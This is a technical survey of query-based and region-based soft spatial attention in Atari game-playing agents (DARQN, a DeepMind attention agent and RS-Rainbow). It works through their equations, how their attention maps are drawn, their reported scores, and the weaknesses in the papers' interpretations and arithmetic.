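# Soft query-based spatial attention in recurrent Atari agents

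## Atari agents, memory and attention: the background

Soft spatial attention is a neural network component that gives every region of an image a weight and outputs a weighted average of the features the network extracted from those regions. Between 2015 and 2019, several research groups built this component or close variants of it into programs that learn to play Atari 2600 games. They wanted to raise scores and to understand the programs better. The weights can be drawn over the game as an attention map, which shows how heavily the program weights each part of the screen at a given moment.

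Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, presented DARQN, a recurrent Atari agent with soft, query-based spatial attention. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, described a more elaborate DeepMind agent whose memory produces explicit queries to the image. Region-sensitive Rainbow (RS-Rainbow), which Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) presented in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, also weights the screen by region, but it has neither a recurrent memory nor a query, so it serves as a contrast. Between them, the three papers use pictures of the attention weights to infer behaviour such as tracking enemies, attending ahead of the player and reading the score. How far these interpretations hold depends on how the agent uses the weights.

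### Playing from pixels

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward. The usual test bed for Atari games is the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs the original games in an emulator. It supplies frames of 210 by 160 pixels and accepts 18 actions, which combine left, right or neither with up, down or neither, with or without the fire button (Fu, Huo and colleagues, *AtariBench*, 2026). Researchers still use it, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) covers ten games where progress has been slow. *AtariBench* also compares general vision-language models with agents trained on a single game, and the single-game agents came first on 14 of the 16 games that allowed the comparison.

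Much of the recipe behind the attention agents goes back to Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose deep Q-network (DQN) learned seven games from the screen and the score. The reward at each step is the change in the game score. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ:

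Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

DARQN and the DeepMind agent both use a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. An agent usually decides once every four frames, and the console draws 60 frames a second, so 100 decisions take less than seven seconds of play.

Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and gave DQN the last four images as a stack. A single image of Breakout shows where the ball is, and the stack also shows which way it is moving.

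They also clipped the rewards during training. Every gain in score became +1 and every loss −1, because scores vary so much between games that one learning rate would not otherwise suit them all. The agent therefore cannot tell a large reward from a small one. In Ms. Pac-Man, a 10-point pellet counts the same as a 200-point ghost. The DeepMind agent likewise confines rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so its predictions of future reward are not predictions of the game score. Lintunen and Machado avoid clipping by compressing the training targets with a square-root function, which keeps large rewards larger than small ones.

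Agents learn from these rewards in two main ways. The first, used by DQN, DARQN and RS-Rainbow, is to estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the return to expect after taking that action now and playing well from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from some exploratory moves. Training moves each estimate towards a slightly better-informed target, the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. For example, if the network predicted 4.3, the reward was 1, the best next Q-value is 4 and γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96, so training raises the prediction slightly.

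The DeepMind agent is an actor-critic. Its network outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and a value estimate, which predicts the return from the current state. The agent uses the policy to choose its moves. During training, actions that turn out better than the value estimate predicted become more probable. Both outputs depend on the same attention mechanism, so a region of the screen can receive attention weight because it helps predict reward, even if it doesn't affect the next move.

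Raw scores are hard to compare across games, so papers rescale them. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give the usual formula for the human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

On this scale, random play scores 0% and a professional human games tester scores 100%. The scale can mislead because the gap between random and human play differs between games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human in Breakout, and 68.4 and 42,054.7 in Seaquest. An agent with 100 points in Breakout therefore scores 341%, while one with 5,000 points in Seaquest scores 12%. A few games with a narrow gap can dominate the mean, so it helps to report the median too.

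### From the screen to a grid of features

All three agents first pass the image through a convolutional network, which slides small filters across it and records their responses at every position. Each filter is a block of learned numbers that responds to one kind of pattern. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output. In RS-Rainbow, the three layers use filters 8, 4 and 3 cells wide that move in steps of 4, 2 and 1, so the 84 by 84 input shrinks to 20 by 20, then 9 by 9, then 7 by 7. Each of the final 49 cells holds a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes what is in that part of the screen. The vector has 64 numbers in RS-Rainbow and 256 in DARQN. The DeepMind agent starts from the full colour frame and ends with a finer grid of 27 by 20. The cells in the final grid are the "regions" to which attention assigns weights.

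The receptive field of a cell is the patch of pixels that can influence it. For the filters just described, it measures 36 by 36 pixels, about 18% of the image. Neighbouring receptive fields lie only 8 pixels apart, so they overlap heavily. The cells therefore don't correspond to the tiles of a 7 by 7 grid, which would each measure 12 by 12 pixels and cover about 2% of the image. For this reason, Yang and colleagues reject the simplest way of drawing their weights, a stretched 7 by 7 overlay, which puts the highlight in the wrong place.

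### What the agents retain from earlier frames

DQN's input is a stack of four images, which spans about a quarter of a second. Sorokin and colleagues, following Hausknecht and Stone, point out that DQN cannot master games that require remembering anything older than that. They use a recurrent network, which carries numbers over from one step to the next.

The usual kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It keeps two vectors, a memory state c and a hidden state h, and updates them at every step:

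cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g
hₜ = o · tanh(cₜ)

Here g is new content, and f, i and o are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state. The network keeps the old number when f is near 1 and i is near 0, and replaces it with new content when f is near 0 and i is near 1. The hidden state is what the rest of the agent uses. The equations don't limit how long a number can last, but training limits what the network learns to keep, because the error signal runs back over a fixed number of steps (4 in DARQN's main experiments, 50 in the DeepMind agent).

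An LSTM holds one list of numbers for the whole screen. A convolutional LSTM, or ConvLSTM, holds one for every cell of the grid and updates each from the cells around it, so it can retain what was where. The DeepMind agent has a ConvLSTM in the part that processes the image and an ordinary LSTM on top. The ConvLSTM makes the agent's attention maps slightly harder to interpret, because its filters are 3 cells wide and can move information one cell per step. A cell may therefore describe something that was in a neighbouring cell one step earlier, as well as the pixels now beneath it.

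### Soft attention, worked through

Suppose the screen has only four regions and shows a scene from Seaquest, an undersea shooting game. The network has computed two short vectors for each region, a key to match against queries and a value to read out (unrelated to the value estimate). The first number of the key is high for fish, and the second is high for the player's submarine. The value holds the speed of whatever is in the region, followed by its horizontal position, from 0 for left to 1 for right. The agent uses its memory to compute the query (1, 0), which amounts to a search for fish.

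| Region | Key | Dot product with query | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left: open water | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |
| Top right: a fish | (3, 0) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 | (5, 1) |
| Bottom left: the submarine | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (2, 0) |
| Bottom right: part of a fish | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | (1, 1) |

The dot product multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in the key and adds up the results. For the top right, that is 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 3. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, 24.80. This gives four positive weights that sum to 1, which form the attention map. Finally, the agent multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results to get (4.24, 0.92), which represents something fast on the right.

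If the query changes to (0, 1) while the screen stays the same, the submarine's region gets 71% of the weight and the other three get about 10% each. Attention that the agent's memory controls in this way is called top-down, to distinguish it from bottom-up attention, which depends only on the image.

Adding up features over all regions, or sum-pooling, discards the layout of the screen. The answer above includes a position only because the values happened to contain one. But every operation is smooth, so ordinary backpropagation can train the whole agent, including its attention.

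Hard attention samples one region according to the weights and passes on only that region. In this example, it picks the top right with probability 0.81. Backpropagation cannot run through a random draw, so training needs a policy-gradient method, which makes a draw more probable when the rewards that follow it are higher than expected.

### Attention maps and saliency maps

An attention map is part of the agent's computation, so if a region's weight is set to zero, its features contribute nothing to the weighted sum. An experimenter makes a saliency map separately, by measuring which pixels affect a trained agent's output, and can do this whether or not the agent uses attention.

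Gradient saliency takes the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole saliency map. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such maps hard to interpret. They argue that this is partly because the pixel changes a gradient picks out tend to produce images unlike any real one.

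Their alternative is perturbation saliency: blur a small spot, run the network again and record how far the output moves. The altered frame is

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

where I is the original, A a blurred copy and M a soft round mask, strongest at the chosen point and fading away from it. The spot's saliency is ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖² for the policy, with π standing for the network's raw action scores, and ½(V(I) − V(I′))² for the value estimate V. Greydanus and colleagues sampled every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 image, which comes to 256 runs per frame. They blurred only the current frame, so an object whose position the agent's memory already holds may score low even if the agent depends on it.

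They also probed the LSTM's memory state by shrinking it by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball hit the paddle, though they caution that the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

RS-Rainbow has features of both kinds of map. The network learns its region scores in training, but the published pictures show the gradient saliency of the highest score in each map. Yang and colleagues call the resulting patch of pixels a gaze. Separate tests are needed to establish why the agent acted, because a bright area in any of these pictures is not enough by itself.

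### The games

Five games supply most of the examples:

- Breakout: the player slides a paddle sideways to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, scores for each brick and loses a life when the ball gets past.
- Seaquest: the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, rescues divers and must surface before the oxygen runs out.
- Ms. Pac-Man: the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, which become edible for a short time after she eats a large pellet.
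- Enduro: the player races through changing light and weather and must overtake a set number of cars each day, with a counter on screen for those still to pass.
- Space Invaders: the player moves a cannon sideways beneath rows of descending aliens, shoots them and dodges their fire.

### Where the three agents differ

The designs differ in whether the agent has a recurrent memory, whether a query from that memory steers the attention, and whether the agent sums the weighted regions into one vector.

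| Agent | Recurrent memory? | Query steers attention? | Regions summed into one vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARQN | Yes, an LSTM | Yes | Yes |
| DeepMind agent | Yes, an LSTM and a ConvLSTM | Yes, four queries per step | Yes, one vector per query |
| RS-Rainbow | No, only the last four frames | No, the image alone sets the weights | No, the 7 by 7 layout remains |

DARQN's second "yes" applies in a looser sense than the worked example suggests. DARQN adds a transformed copy of the LSTM's hidden state to each region's features, and a small network scores the result, whereas the DeepMind agent takes dot products. In both agents, the same screen can produce different attention maps if the memory differs. In RS-Rainbow, the same four frames always produce the same map, and the later layers receive all 49 regions in their original positions, some scaled up and some scaled down.

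## The Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network (2015)

DARQN's five developers were teammates at a 2015 hackathon, DeepHack.Game. Sorokin and colleagues wanted a smaller network than DQN, which then took 12 to 14 days to train on a graphics processor, and a way to see which parts of the screen the network was using.

The Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network (DARQN) builds on the Deep Recurrent Q-Network (DRQN), which Hausknecht and Stone (2015) introduced in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. DRQN replaces DQN's first fully connected layer with an LSTM. It receives one frame at a time instead of four, so the LSTM has to combine information from successive frames to determine which way a ball is moving. On nine ordinary Atari games, DRQN did about as well as DQN, scoring significantly higher in Frostbite and significantly lower in Beam Rider. It did far better than DQN in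 a version of Pong where each frame had a 50% chance of being blank (12.1 points against −9.9), but Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic advantage across ten games altered in this way.

### One time step

DARQN places an attention network between the convolutional layers and the LSTM. At each step:

1. The agent receives one greyscale frame of 84 by 84 pixels.
2. Three convolutional layers turn the frame into 256 feature maps, each 7 by 7. Taking the 256 numbers at each position gives 49 region vectors, v₁ to v₄₉.
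3. The attention network gives each region vector a score, which also depends on hₜ₋₁, the hidden state the LSTM produced at the previous step. A softmax turns the 49 scores into weights.
4. The agent multiplies each region vector by its weight and adds up the results. Sorokin and colleagues call the sum the context vector, zₜ. It has 256 numbers.
5. The LSTM combines zₜ with its previous hidden state and memory state to produce a new hidden state, hₜ.
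6. A linear layer turns hₜ into one Q-value for each action. The attention network will use the same hₜ on the next frame.

The LSTM receives only 256 numbers about the screen, although the convolutional layers produce 49 × 256 = 12,544. The attention also uses the LSTM's hidden state from the previous step. If a fish appears at the edge of the screen, its features can raise that region's score immediately, but the hidden state cannot reflect the fish until the next step.

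### The score, and how memory steers it

The score of region i is

eᵢ = u · tanh(A vᵢ + b + W hₜ₋₁) + c

where A and W are learned matrices, b and u are learned lists of 256 numbers, and c is a single learned number. The softmax and the weighted sum are then

gᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e₄₉))
zₜ = g₁v₁ + … + g₄₉v₄₉

This kind of score comes from machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) used it to choose which words of an English sentence the network should draw on for the next French word. The network compared each source word with the hidden state it had just before producing the new word. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to image captions, with a 14 by 14 grid of image regions in place of the source words. DARQN applies it to a game screen that changes at every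 step.

Mott and colleagues use a dot product, whereas this score adds the memory's contribution, W hₜ₋₁, to each region's features and applies a tanh to the sum. The hidden state affects the attention weights only because tanh is nonlinear. W hₜ₋₁ is the same for all 49 regions, so without the tanh it would change every score by the same amount, which would leave the softmax weights unchanged. Because tanh is steep around zero and levels off near 1 and −1, the same addition can change some regions' scores more than others.

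A made-up example with two regions and two units shows the effect. The first unit responds to fish and the second to the oxygen gauge. A vᵢ is (2, 0) for the region with a fish and (0, 2) for the region with the gauge. Both entries of u are 3, and b and c are zero.

| W hₜ₋₁ | Score, fish region | Score, gauge region | Weight, fish region | Weight, gauge region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.89 | 2.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
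| (0, 3) | 5.88 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| (3, 0) | 3.00 | 5.88 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In the second row, the hidden state adds 3 to the gauge unit. That unit's output is now 0.995 in the fish region and almost exactly 1 in the gauge region, so it no longer helps to tell the regions apart. The fish unit still does, and the fish region gets 95% of the weight. The hidden state acts as a query by saturating one detector and leaving the other sensitive. DARQN has 256 such units, and training can set them in many other ways, but memory can influence the attention map only through the tanh function.

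DARQN also uses the same region vectors for scoring and reading out, whereas the DeepMind agent uses separate keys and values.

### Where the smaller size comes from

For Seaquest, which uses all 18 actions, Sorokin and colleagues count 845,171 adjustable parameters in the soft-attention version, 845,428 in the hard-attention version and 1,693,362 in DQN.

The layer sizes account for the difference. DQN connects all 3,136 numbers from its last convolutional layer to 512 units, and this one layer holds 1,606,144 parameters, or 95% of the network. DARQN first takes a weighted sum of the regions, so its LSTM receives only 256 inputs from the image and holds 526,336 parameters. The attention network adds another 131,585. If the LSTM received all 12,544 numbers separately, it would need 12.8 million connections for those inputs alone. The weighted sum therefore keeps DARQN small, but it also discards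 the layout of the screen.

Sorokin and colleagues report the same parameter count for DRQN as for DQN. This is hard to reconcile with Hausknecht and Stone's design, in which the LSTM has as many units as the layer it replaces. An LSTM computes its three gates and its new content from the same inputs, using separate weights for each, so one of that size would need about 7.5 million parameters.

### Training the soft version

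Soft DARQN uses DQN's learning rule, which moves each Q-value towards its target, Y. The error propagates back through the LSTM and the weighted sum into the attention network and the convolutional layers. The attention network has no separate training signal, so it learns only to make the Q-values more accurate.

The agent also keeps two techniques from DQN that stabilize learning. It stores its last 500,000 experiences in a replay memory and trains on a random sample of 32 every four steps. It computes the targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps, so that the targets don't change with every update.

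For each batch, Sorokin and colleagues set the LSTM's hidden and memory states to zero and unrolled it over four consecutive steps. Hausknecht and Stone, who trained the same way but with ten steps, note that starting from zero makes it harder for an LSTM to learn anything that spans more time than the unrolled steps. Each step takes a single frame, so four steps cover the same stretch of play as DQN's four-frame input, and no training update in the main experiments reached further back than that.

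### Training the hard version

Hard DARQN uses the same attention network, but draws one region according to the 49 weights and passes only that region's vector to the LSTM. Sorokin and colleagues trained the attention network with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. It adjusts the network's parameters θ in proportion to

∇ log π(i) × (Y − G)

where π(i) is the probability of the region drawn and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. G is a baseline, the agent's own prediction of Y, which it computes from the hidden state with one extra linear layer. The layer has 256 weights and an offset, which is exactly the 257 parameters by which the hard model exceeds the soft one. When the target turns out higher than the baseline, the region drawn becomes more likely next time, and when it turns out lower, less likely. (The update rule in the DARQN paper has G − Y, which would do the reverse of what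 its text describes. Y − G is the standard form.)

The baseline reduces noise in the updates. Suppose the agent draws a region that had probability 0.81, and the target is 5. The gradient of log π(i) with respect to that region's score is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. With a baseline of 4.5, the score moves in proportion to 0.19 × (5 − 4.5) = 0.095. Without a baseline, it moves in proportion to 0.19 × 5 = 0.95, ten times as far, and it rises after any draw with a positive target, even a poor one. These errors average out over many draws, but each update is much less reliable than it would be with a baseline.

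Sorokin and colleagues borrowed another remedy from Xu and colleagues. At each step, the LSTM had a 50% chance of receiving the soft context vector instead of the single region. They also tried Xu and colleagues' entropy term, which favours spreading out the probabilities, but it brought no improvement.

The hard model's convolutional layers started with the weights of a trained soft model, so it did not have to learn to process images from scratch. This head start makes its lower scores in four of the five games stronger evidence against this way of training hard attention.

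### Scores in five games

Sorokin and colleagues trained each agent for 5 million steps, in 100 epochs of 50,000. At four frames per step, this is 20 million frames, or about 93 hours of play. After each epoch they let the agent play for 25,000 steps, with 5% of its moves chosen at random, and recorded its average score per game. The table gives the best of the 100 averages. They ran DQN and DRQN themselves for the comparison. In Tutankham the player explores a tomb for treasure and shoots its creatures, and in Gopher the player guards carrots from a burrowing gopher.

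| Game | Soft DARQN | Hard DARQN | DRQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 11 | 20 | 72 | 241 |
| Seaquest | 7,263 | 3,005 | 1,421 | 1,284 |
| Space Invaders | 650 | 558 | 571 | 916 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 128 | 181 | 197 |
| Gopher | 5,356 | 2,510 | 3,512 | 1,976 |

Soft DARQN clearly beat DQN in Seaquest and Gopher, tied in Tutankham, and lost in Space Invaders and Breakout. DRQN is a closer comparison for judging the effect of attention because it also has an LSTM and receives one frame at a time. Soft DARQN scored higher than DRQN in every game except Breakout. This comparison is also imperfect, because DRQN ran on different software and updated its weights at every step, four times as often as DARQN.

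Reporting each agent's best score across training overstates the performance of all four agents. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out that this score is a biased estimate of how well an agent plays at its best, and that it hides any later decline. If an agent's true level stayed constant and its 100 evaluation scores were normally distributed around it, the best would be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. Evaluating the chosen agent again would remove the bias. Sorokin and colleagues report neither a second evaluation nor repeated training runs, so the smaller gaps in the table, such as 650 against 571, could be due to chance.

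The Seaquest result is much harder to dismiss. Machado and colleagues trained DQN five times and recorded Seaquest scores at four points in training. The standard deviation between runs was never above 741, while soft DARQN's lead over DQN is 5,979. Sorokin and colleagues' DQN also does not seem to have been unusually weak at this game. Its score in the table, 1,284, falls between the averages that Machado and colleagues' DQN reached after 10 million frames (312) and 50 million frames (1,431). The comparison is only rough, because Machado and colleagues averaged scores during training and made the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time.

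DQN can do better with more training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) lists DQN's published scores after 50 million steps, ten times as many as in the DARQN experiments. These include 401 in Breakout, 5,286 in Seaquest and 8,520 in Gopher. Soft DARQN scored higher in Seaquest, though under a different evaluation, and lower in the other two games.

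Their list of random and human scores also puts the five games on a common scale. Soft DARQN's human-normalised scores are similar in Seaquest, its main success (36%), and Breakout, its main failure (31%). (Their human reference for Seaquest is 20,182, less than half the figure quoted earlier.) Soft DARQN's median over the five games is 36%, against 83% for DQN. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that their model has "a greater generalization ability" because it beats DQN in some games with fewer parameters. However, each agent played the same game in training and evaluation, so the scores measure how well it learned that game and are weak evidence about generalisation.

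Hard DARQN scored less than half as much as the soft version in Seaquest. It never learned that the submarine has to surface regularly for air. Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of policy-gradient methods to settle on a strategy that small changes can't improve, even when a very different one would score more. This explanation fits the game, because surfacing takes many coordinated moves, but they did not test it.

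### The failure in Breakout

All three agents with an LSTM did worse than DQN in Breakout. Sorokin and colleagues suggested that four unroll steps were too few and trained both versions of DARQN again with ten. Scores improved somewhat, but neither version matched DQN. In this test, the hard model again started from the convolutional weights of a soft model trained with four steps.

Short unrolling can't be the whole explanation, because DRQN also trained with four steps and scored 72, more than six times soft DARQN's score. DRQN's extra weight updates may account for part of that gap. Another difference is that DRQN's LSTM receives the features of every region separately, while DARQN's receives only their sum. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues later suggested in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) that such a sum may lose the positions of the ball and paddle.

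### How the attention pictures were made

The attention network produces 49 weights per frame, which must be enlarged to 84 by 84 pixels to display them over the game image. Xu and colleagues had enlarged their 14 by 14 maps by a factor of 16 and blurred the result. Sorokin and colleagues instead filled 256 maps of 7 by 7 with the attention weights and scaled them up to full size through layers with the same structure as DARQN's convolutional network. They then reduced the values to make the bright spots more transparent, so the game remained visible underneath.

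This method spreads each weight over the patch of pixels that could have influenced its region, which avoids the misplaced highlights of a simple stretched grid but blurs the picture. Each patch is 36 pixels wide and starts 8 pixels after the previous one, so a pixel near the middle of the screen lies in as many as 25 patches, while a corner pixel lies in only one. Unless the drawing corrects for this overlap, 49 equal weights would produce a picture that is bright in the middle and dark at the edges. Brightness near the edge of the screen, where many games display the score or remaining lives, may therefore understate the weight there.

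In visualizations of the hard attention model, a bright patch marks a region the agent was likely to read, but the agent may have read a different one. The network outputs a probability for each region, and the agent samples one region from these probabilities and reads only that one.

The paper shows four short sequences, one from Breakout and one from Seaquest for each version of DARQN, and the team also posted videos. The captions describe attention to the ball, to enemies and to the oxygen gauge. Sorokin and colleagues call the sequences "some examples" and don't say how they chose them or how often the same pattern occurred. The two agents in the Breakout sequences scored 11 and 20 in that game, so attention to the ball, if that is what the sequences show, was not enough for good play.

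Sorokin and colleagues describe the highlighted regions as the ones the agent focuses on when it makes decisions. The attention weights control what reaches the LSTM, but the Q-values also depend on the LSTM's existing state and on how it uses the context vector. The paper doesn't test whether the agent would act differently if a highlighted object were removed or moved, or if its region's weight were set to zero.

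## Region-sensitive Rainbow (2018)

Unlike DARQN, RS-Rainbow has no LSTM and keeps its weighted regions separate. Yang and colleagues wanted an agent that produces its own explanatory pictures, and expected the extra layer to improve its play too.

The agent is a modified version of Rainbow, which is DQN with six published improvements. One improvement trains more often on the experiences the network predicted worst. Another adds up the rewards from three steps before estimating the rest. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) found in *Rainbow* that removing either of these two lowered performance the most. With all six, Rainbow reached a median human-normalised score of 223% over 57 games, against 79% for DQN.

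### From four frames to Q-values

At each step:

1. The agent receives its last four greyscale frames as a stack, each 84 by 84 pixels.
2. Three convolutional layers turn the stack into 64 feature maps, each 7 by 7, so each of the 49 regions has a vector of 64 numbers.
3. The agent divides each vector by its own length, an operation called L2 normalisation. All 49 vectors now have length 1.
4. Two further layers give each region two scores, which form two score maps of 7 by 7.
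5. A softmax or a sigmoid function, depending on the game, turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1.
6. The agent multiplies the region vectors by the weights from the first map, does the same with the second map, and adds the two weighted copies together, region by region. The result is still a 7 by 7 grid with 64 numbers in each cell.
7. Two sets of fully connected layers process this grid. One estimates how good the situation is, and the other estimates how much better or worse each action is than the average action. Together they produce the Q-values.

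The layers in step 4 are 1 × 1 convolutions, which process each region separately with the same learned numbers. The score of region i in map n is

sₙᵢ = uₙ · ELU(W vᵢ + b) + cₙ

where vᵢ is the region's normalised vector and W, b, uₙ and cₙ are learned. The ELU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones into the range from −1 to 0. Apart from that function, this is DARQN's score without the term for the hidden state.

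The scoring layers are small. Nikulin and colleagues count 34,306 extra parameters in their reimplementation, about 2% of the network, which is exactly the number in two such layers if the first has 512 units. Unlike DARQN, RS-Rainbow doesn't shrink the rest of the network, because its fully connected layers still receive all 3,136 numbers from the grid.

Normalisation makes the weights easier to interpret because the length of the vector that a region passes on then depends only on its weights. Otherwise, a region with large features could strongly affect later layers despite a low weight.

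Step 6 limits what the two maps can do separately. If region i has weight pᵢ in the first map and qᵢ in the second, the agent passes on

pᵢvᵢ + qᵢvᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)vᵢ

The later layers therefore receive only the total, so weights of 0.6 and 0.1 have the same effect as weights of 0.1 and 0.6. In Enduro, Yang and colleagues found that one map usually highlighted the player's car and the other highlighted cars ahead, and they concluded that the agent keeps the two kinds of object separate. The scoring layers may have specialised in this way, but the later layers receive no information about which map highlighted a region. They can distinguish the player's car from other cars only by the region's position and features.

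### Softmax or sigmoid

Yang and colleagues used a sigmoid in Space Invaders and Seaquest and a softmax in the other games. The sigmoid converts each score s to 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) without regard to the other regions. The scores from the earlier four-region Seaquest example show the difference:

| Region | Score | Softmax weight | Sigmoid weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left: open water | 0 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
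| Top right: a fish | 3 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Bottom left: the submarine | 0 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Bottom right: part of a fish | 1 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

A softmax makthe weights sum to a fixed total, so a high weight in one region means low weights elsewhere, whereas a sigmoid can give every region a high weight at once. In this example, the fish still has the highest weight under the sigmoid, but open water has more than half as much. A picture showing only the top region would look the same in both cases.

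### Attention without a query or memory

RS-Rainbow's attention weights depend only on its last four frames, so it can't shift attention from the fish to the submarine while the screen stays the same, as changing the query did in the earlier example. It also can't give weight to a place because an enemy was there two seconds ago, unless the current frames still show some sign of it. Rainbow explores by adding random noise to its fully connected layers, which come after the weighting, so the noise doesn't alter the attention maps.

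The agent's lack of memory matters less when the game displays the relevant information. For example, Yang and colleagues describe how, near the end of a day's race in Enduro, the agent's attention moves to the mileage board, which shows how many cars remain.

Because the scoring layers process regions separately, a region's score depends only on the patch of screen behind it. A ghost in one corner of the maze gets the same score wherever Ms. Pac-Man is, provided the ghost's patch looks the same. A region can still become the highest-scoring one without any change in its patch if the previous leader's score falls. Scoring regions separately complicates any claim that the gaze "predicts" where a distant object will go, such as Yang and colleagues' account of the maze's warp tunnels.

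They themselves distinguish the design from attention in the usual sense, since it doesn't match a query against keys or return one combined answer.

### Three ways to draw the maps

Yang and colleagues compared three kinds of visualization. The simplest enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of weights and overlays it on the game image. As explained earlier, this puts the highlights in the wrong place.

The other two start from the highest score in each map. They take its gradient with respect to every input pixel:

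Gₙ = ∂(maxᵢ sₙᵢ) / ∂S

where S is the stack of frames. They then take absolute values and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. The soft mask multiplies the game image by these numbers, so pixels with larger gradients look brighter. The binary mask turns each number into 0 or 1 first, so each pixel is either fully visible or black.

Both masks highlighted the right place, but Yang and colleagues chose the binary one because it was clearer than the soft one, which looked fuzzy and ragged. Nikulin and colleagues considered the same gradient method for their own agent and call it mathematically sounder than enlarging the weights, but extremely noisy. A binary mask hides much of that noise but does not remove it from the underlying gradient.

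Like other gradient methods, this one is much faster than perturbation saliency. It also produces a compact patch, because it uses the score before the softmax. A softmax weight depends on all 49 scores, so its gradient would spread over the whole screen.

The binary mask doesn't show how much weight a region received. Under a softmax over 49 regions, the top region could have 80% of the weight or barely more than 2%, and the picture could be the same. A region with almost as much weight as the top one doesn't appear at all. The gradient can also miss pixels that matter, because it underestimates a pixel's importance once its contribution has levelled off. Yang and colleagues criticise earlier saliency methods for the same weakness.

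The paper defines a gaze as the region with the highest importance, and adds that this region contributes the most to the predicted Q-value. That doesn't follow, because the fully connected layers multiply each input by a learned connection strength. A feature with an importance weight of 0.1 and a connection strength of 20 contributes more than a feature of equal value with an importance weight of 0.8 and a connection strength of 1.

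### How much of the screen a gaze covers

The filter sizes determine how precisely a gaze can locate anything. They give each cell the receptive field mentioned earlier, 36 by 36 pixels or about 18% of the screen. Working back from one cell of the final grid:

- The cell receives input from a block 3 cells wide in the second layer's grid.
- Each of those cells covers 4 cells of the first layer's grid, and neighbours are 2 apart, so the three together span 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 cells.
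- Each of those covers 8 pixels, and neighbours are 4 apart, so the eight together span 8 + 7 × 4 = 36 pixels.

The scoring layers don't widen this patch, because they process one cell at a time. At the game's original resolution of 160 by 210, the patch is about 69 pixels wide and 90 tall. The binary mask may show less than the full patch, since it drops pixels with small gradients. Two gazes that don't overlap can together cover up to 37% of the screen.

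A patch of this size often holds several objects. One gaze in Ms. Pac-Man contains three edible ghosts, and one in Frostbite contains both the player and the igloo that the player builds by jumping across ice blocks. The picture then doesn't show which object raised the score. A label such as "player tracker", which Yang and colleagues give to one Enduro gaze, is therefore an interpretation of what the patches have in common over many frames. That gaze also includes a stretch of road where other cars can appear.

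Nikulin and colleagues compared a network with the usual convolutional layers to one with much smaller receptive fields. The second produced sharper maps but generally scored lower. They attribute at least part of the drop to sum-pooling, which the second network needed to fit into memory, so the experiment doesn't show that sharper maps must reduce scores.

### Scores against two versions of Rainbow

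The 2018 version of the paper reports scores in six games. Yang and colleagues trained RS-Rainbow and their own copy of Rainbow for 50 million steps per game, then averaged each agent's score over 200 test games. Each test game began with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, to vary the starting position. They also listed the Rainbow scores published by Hessel and colleagues under the same starting conditions.

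| Game | Rainbow, published | Rainbow, rerun | RS-Rainbow | Change from rerun | Change from published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,850 | 17,657 | 26,722 | +51% | +59% |
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,380 | 6,686 | 7,219 | +8% | +34% |
| Space Invaders | 18,789 | 3,001 | 19,670 | +555% | +5% |
| Enduro | 2,126 | 2,345 | 2,246 | −4% | +6% |
| Seaquest | 15,899 | 73,601 | 245,307 | +233% | +1,443% |

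The paper reports a 655% improvement on Space Invaders, but RS-Rainbow's score is 655% of the rerun's score, so the increase is 555%. The 333% reported for Seaquest has the same error and should be 233%.

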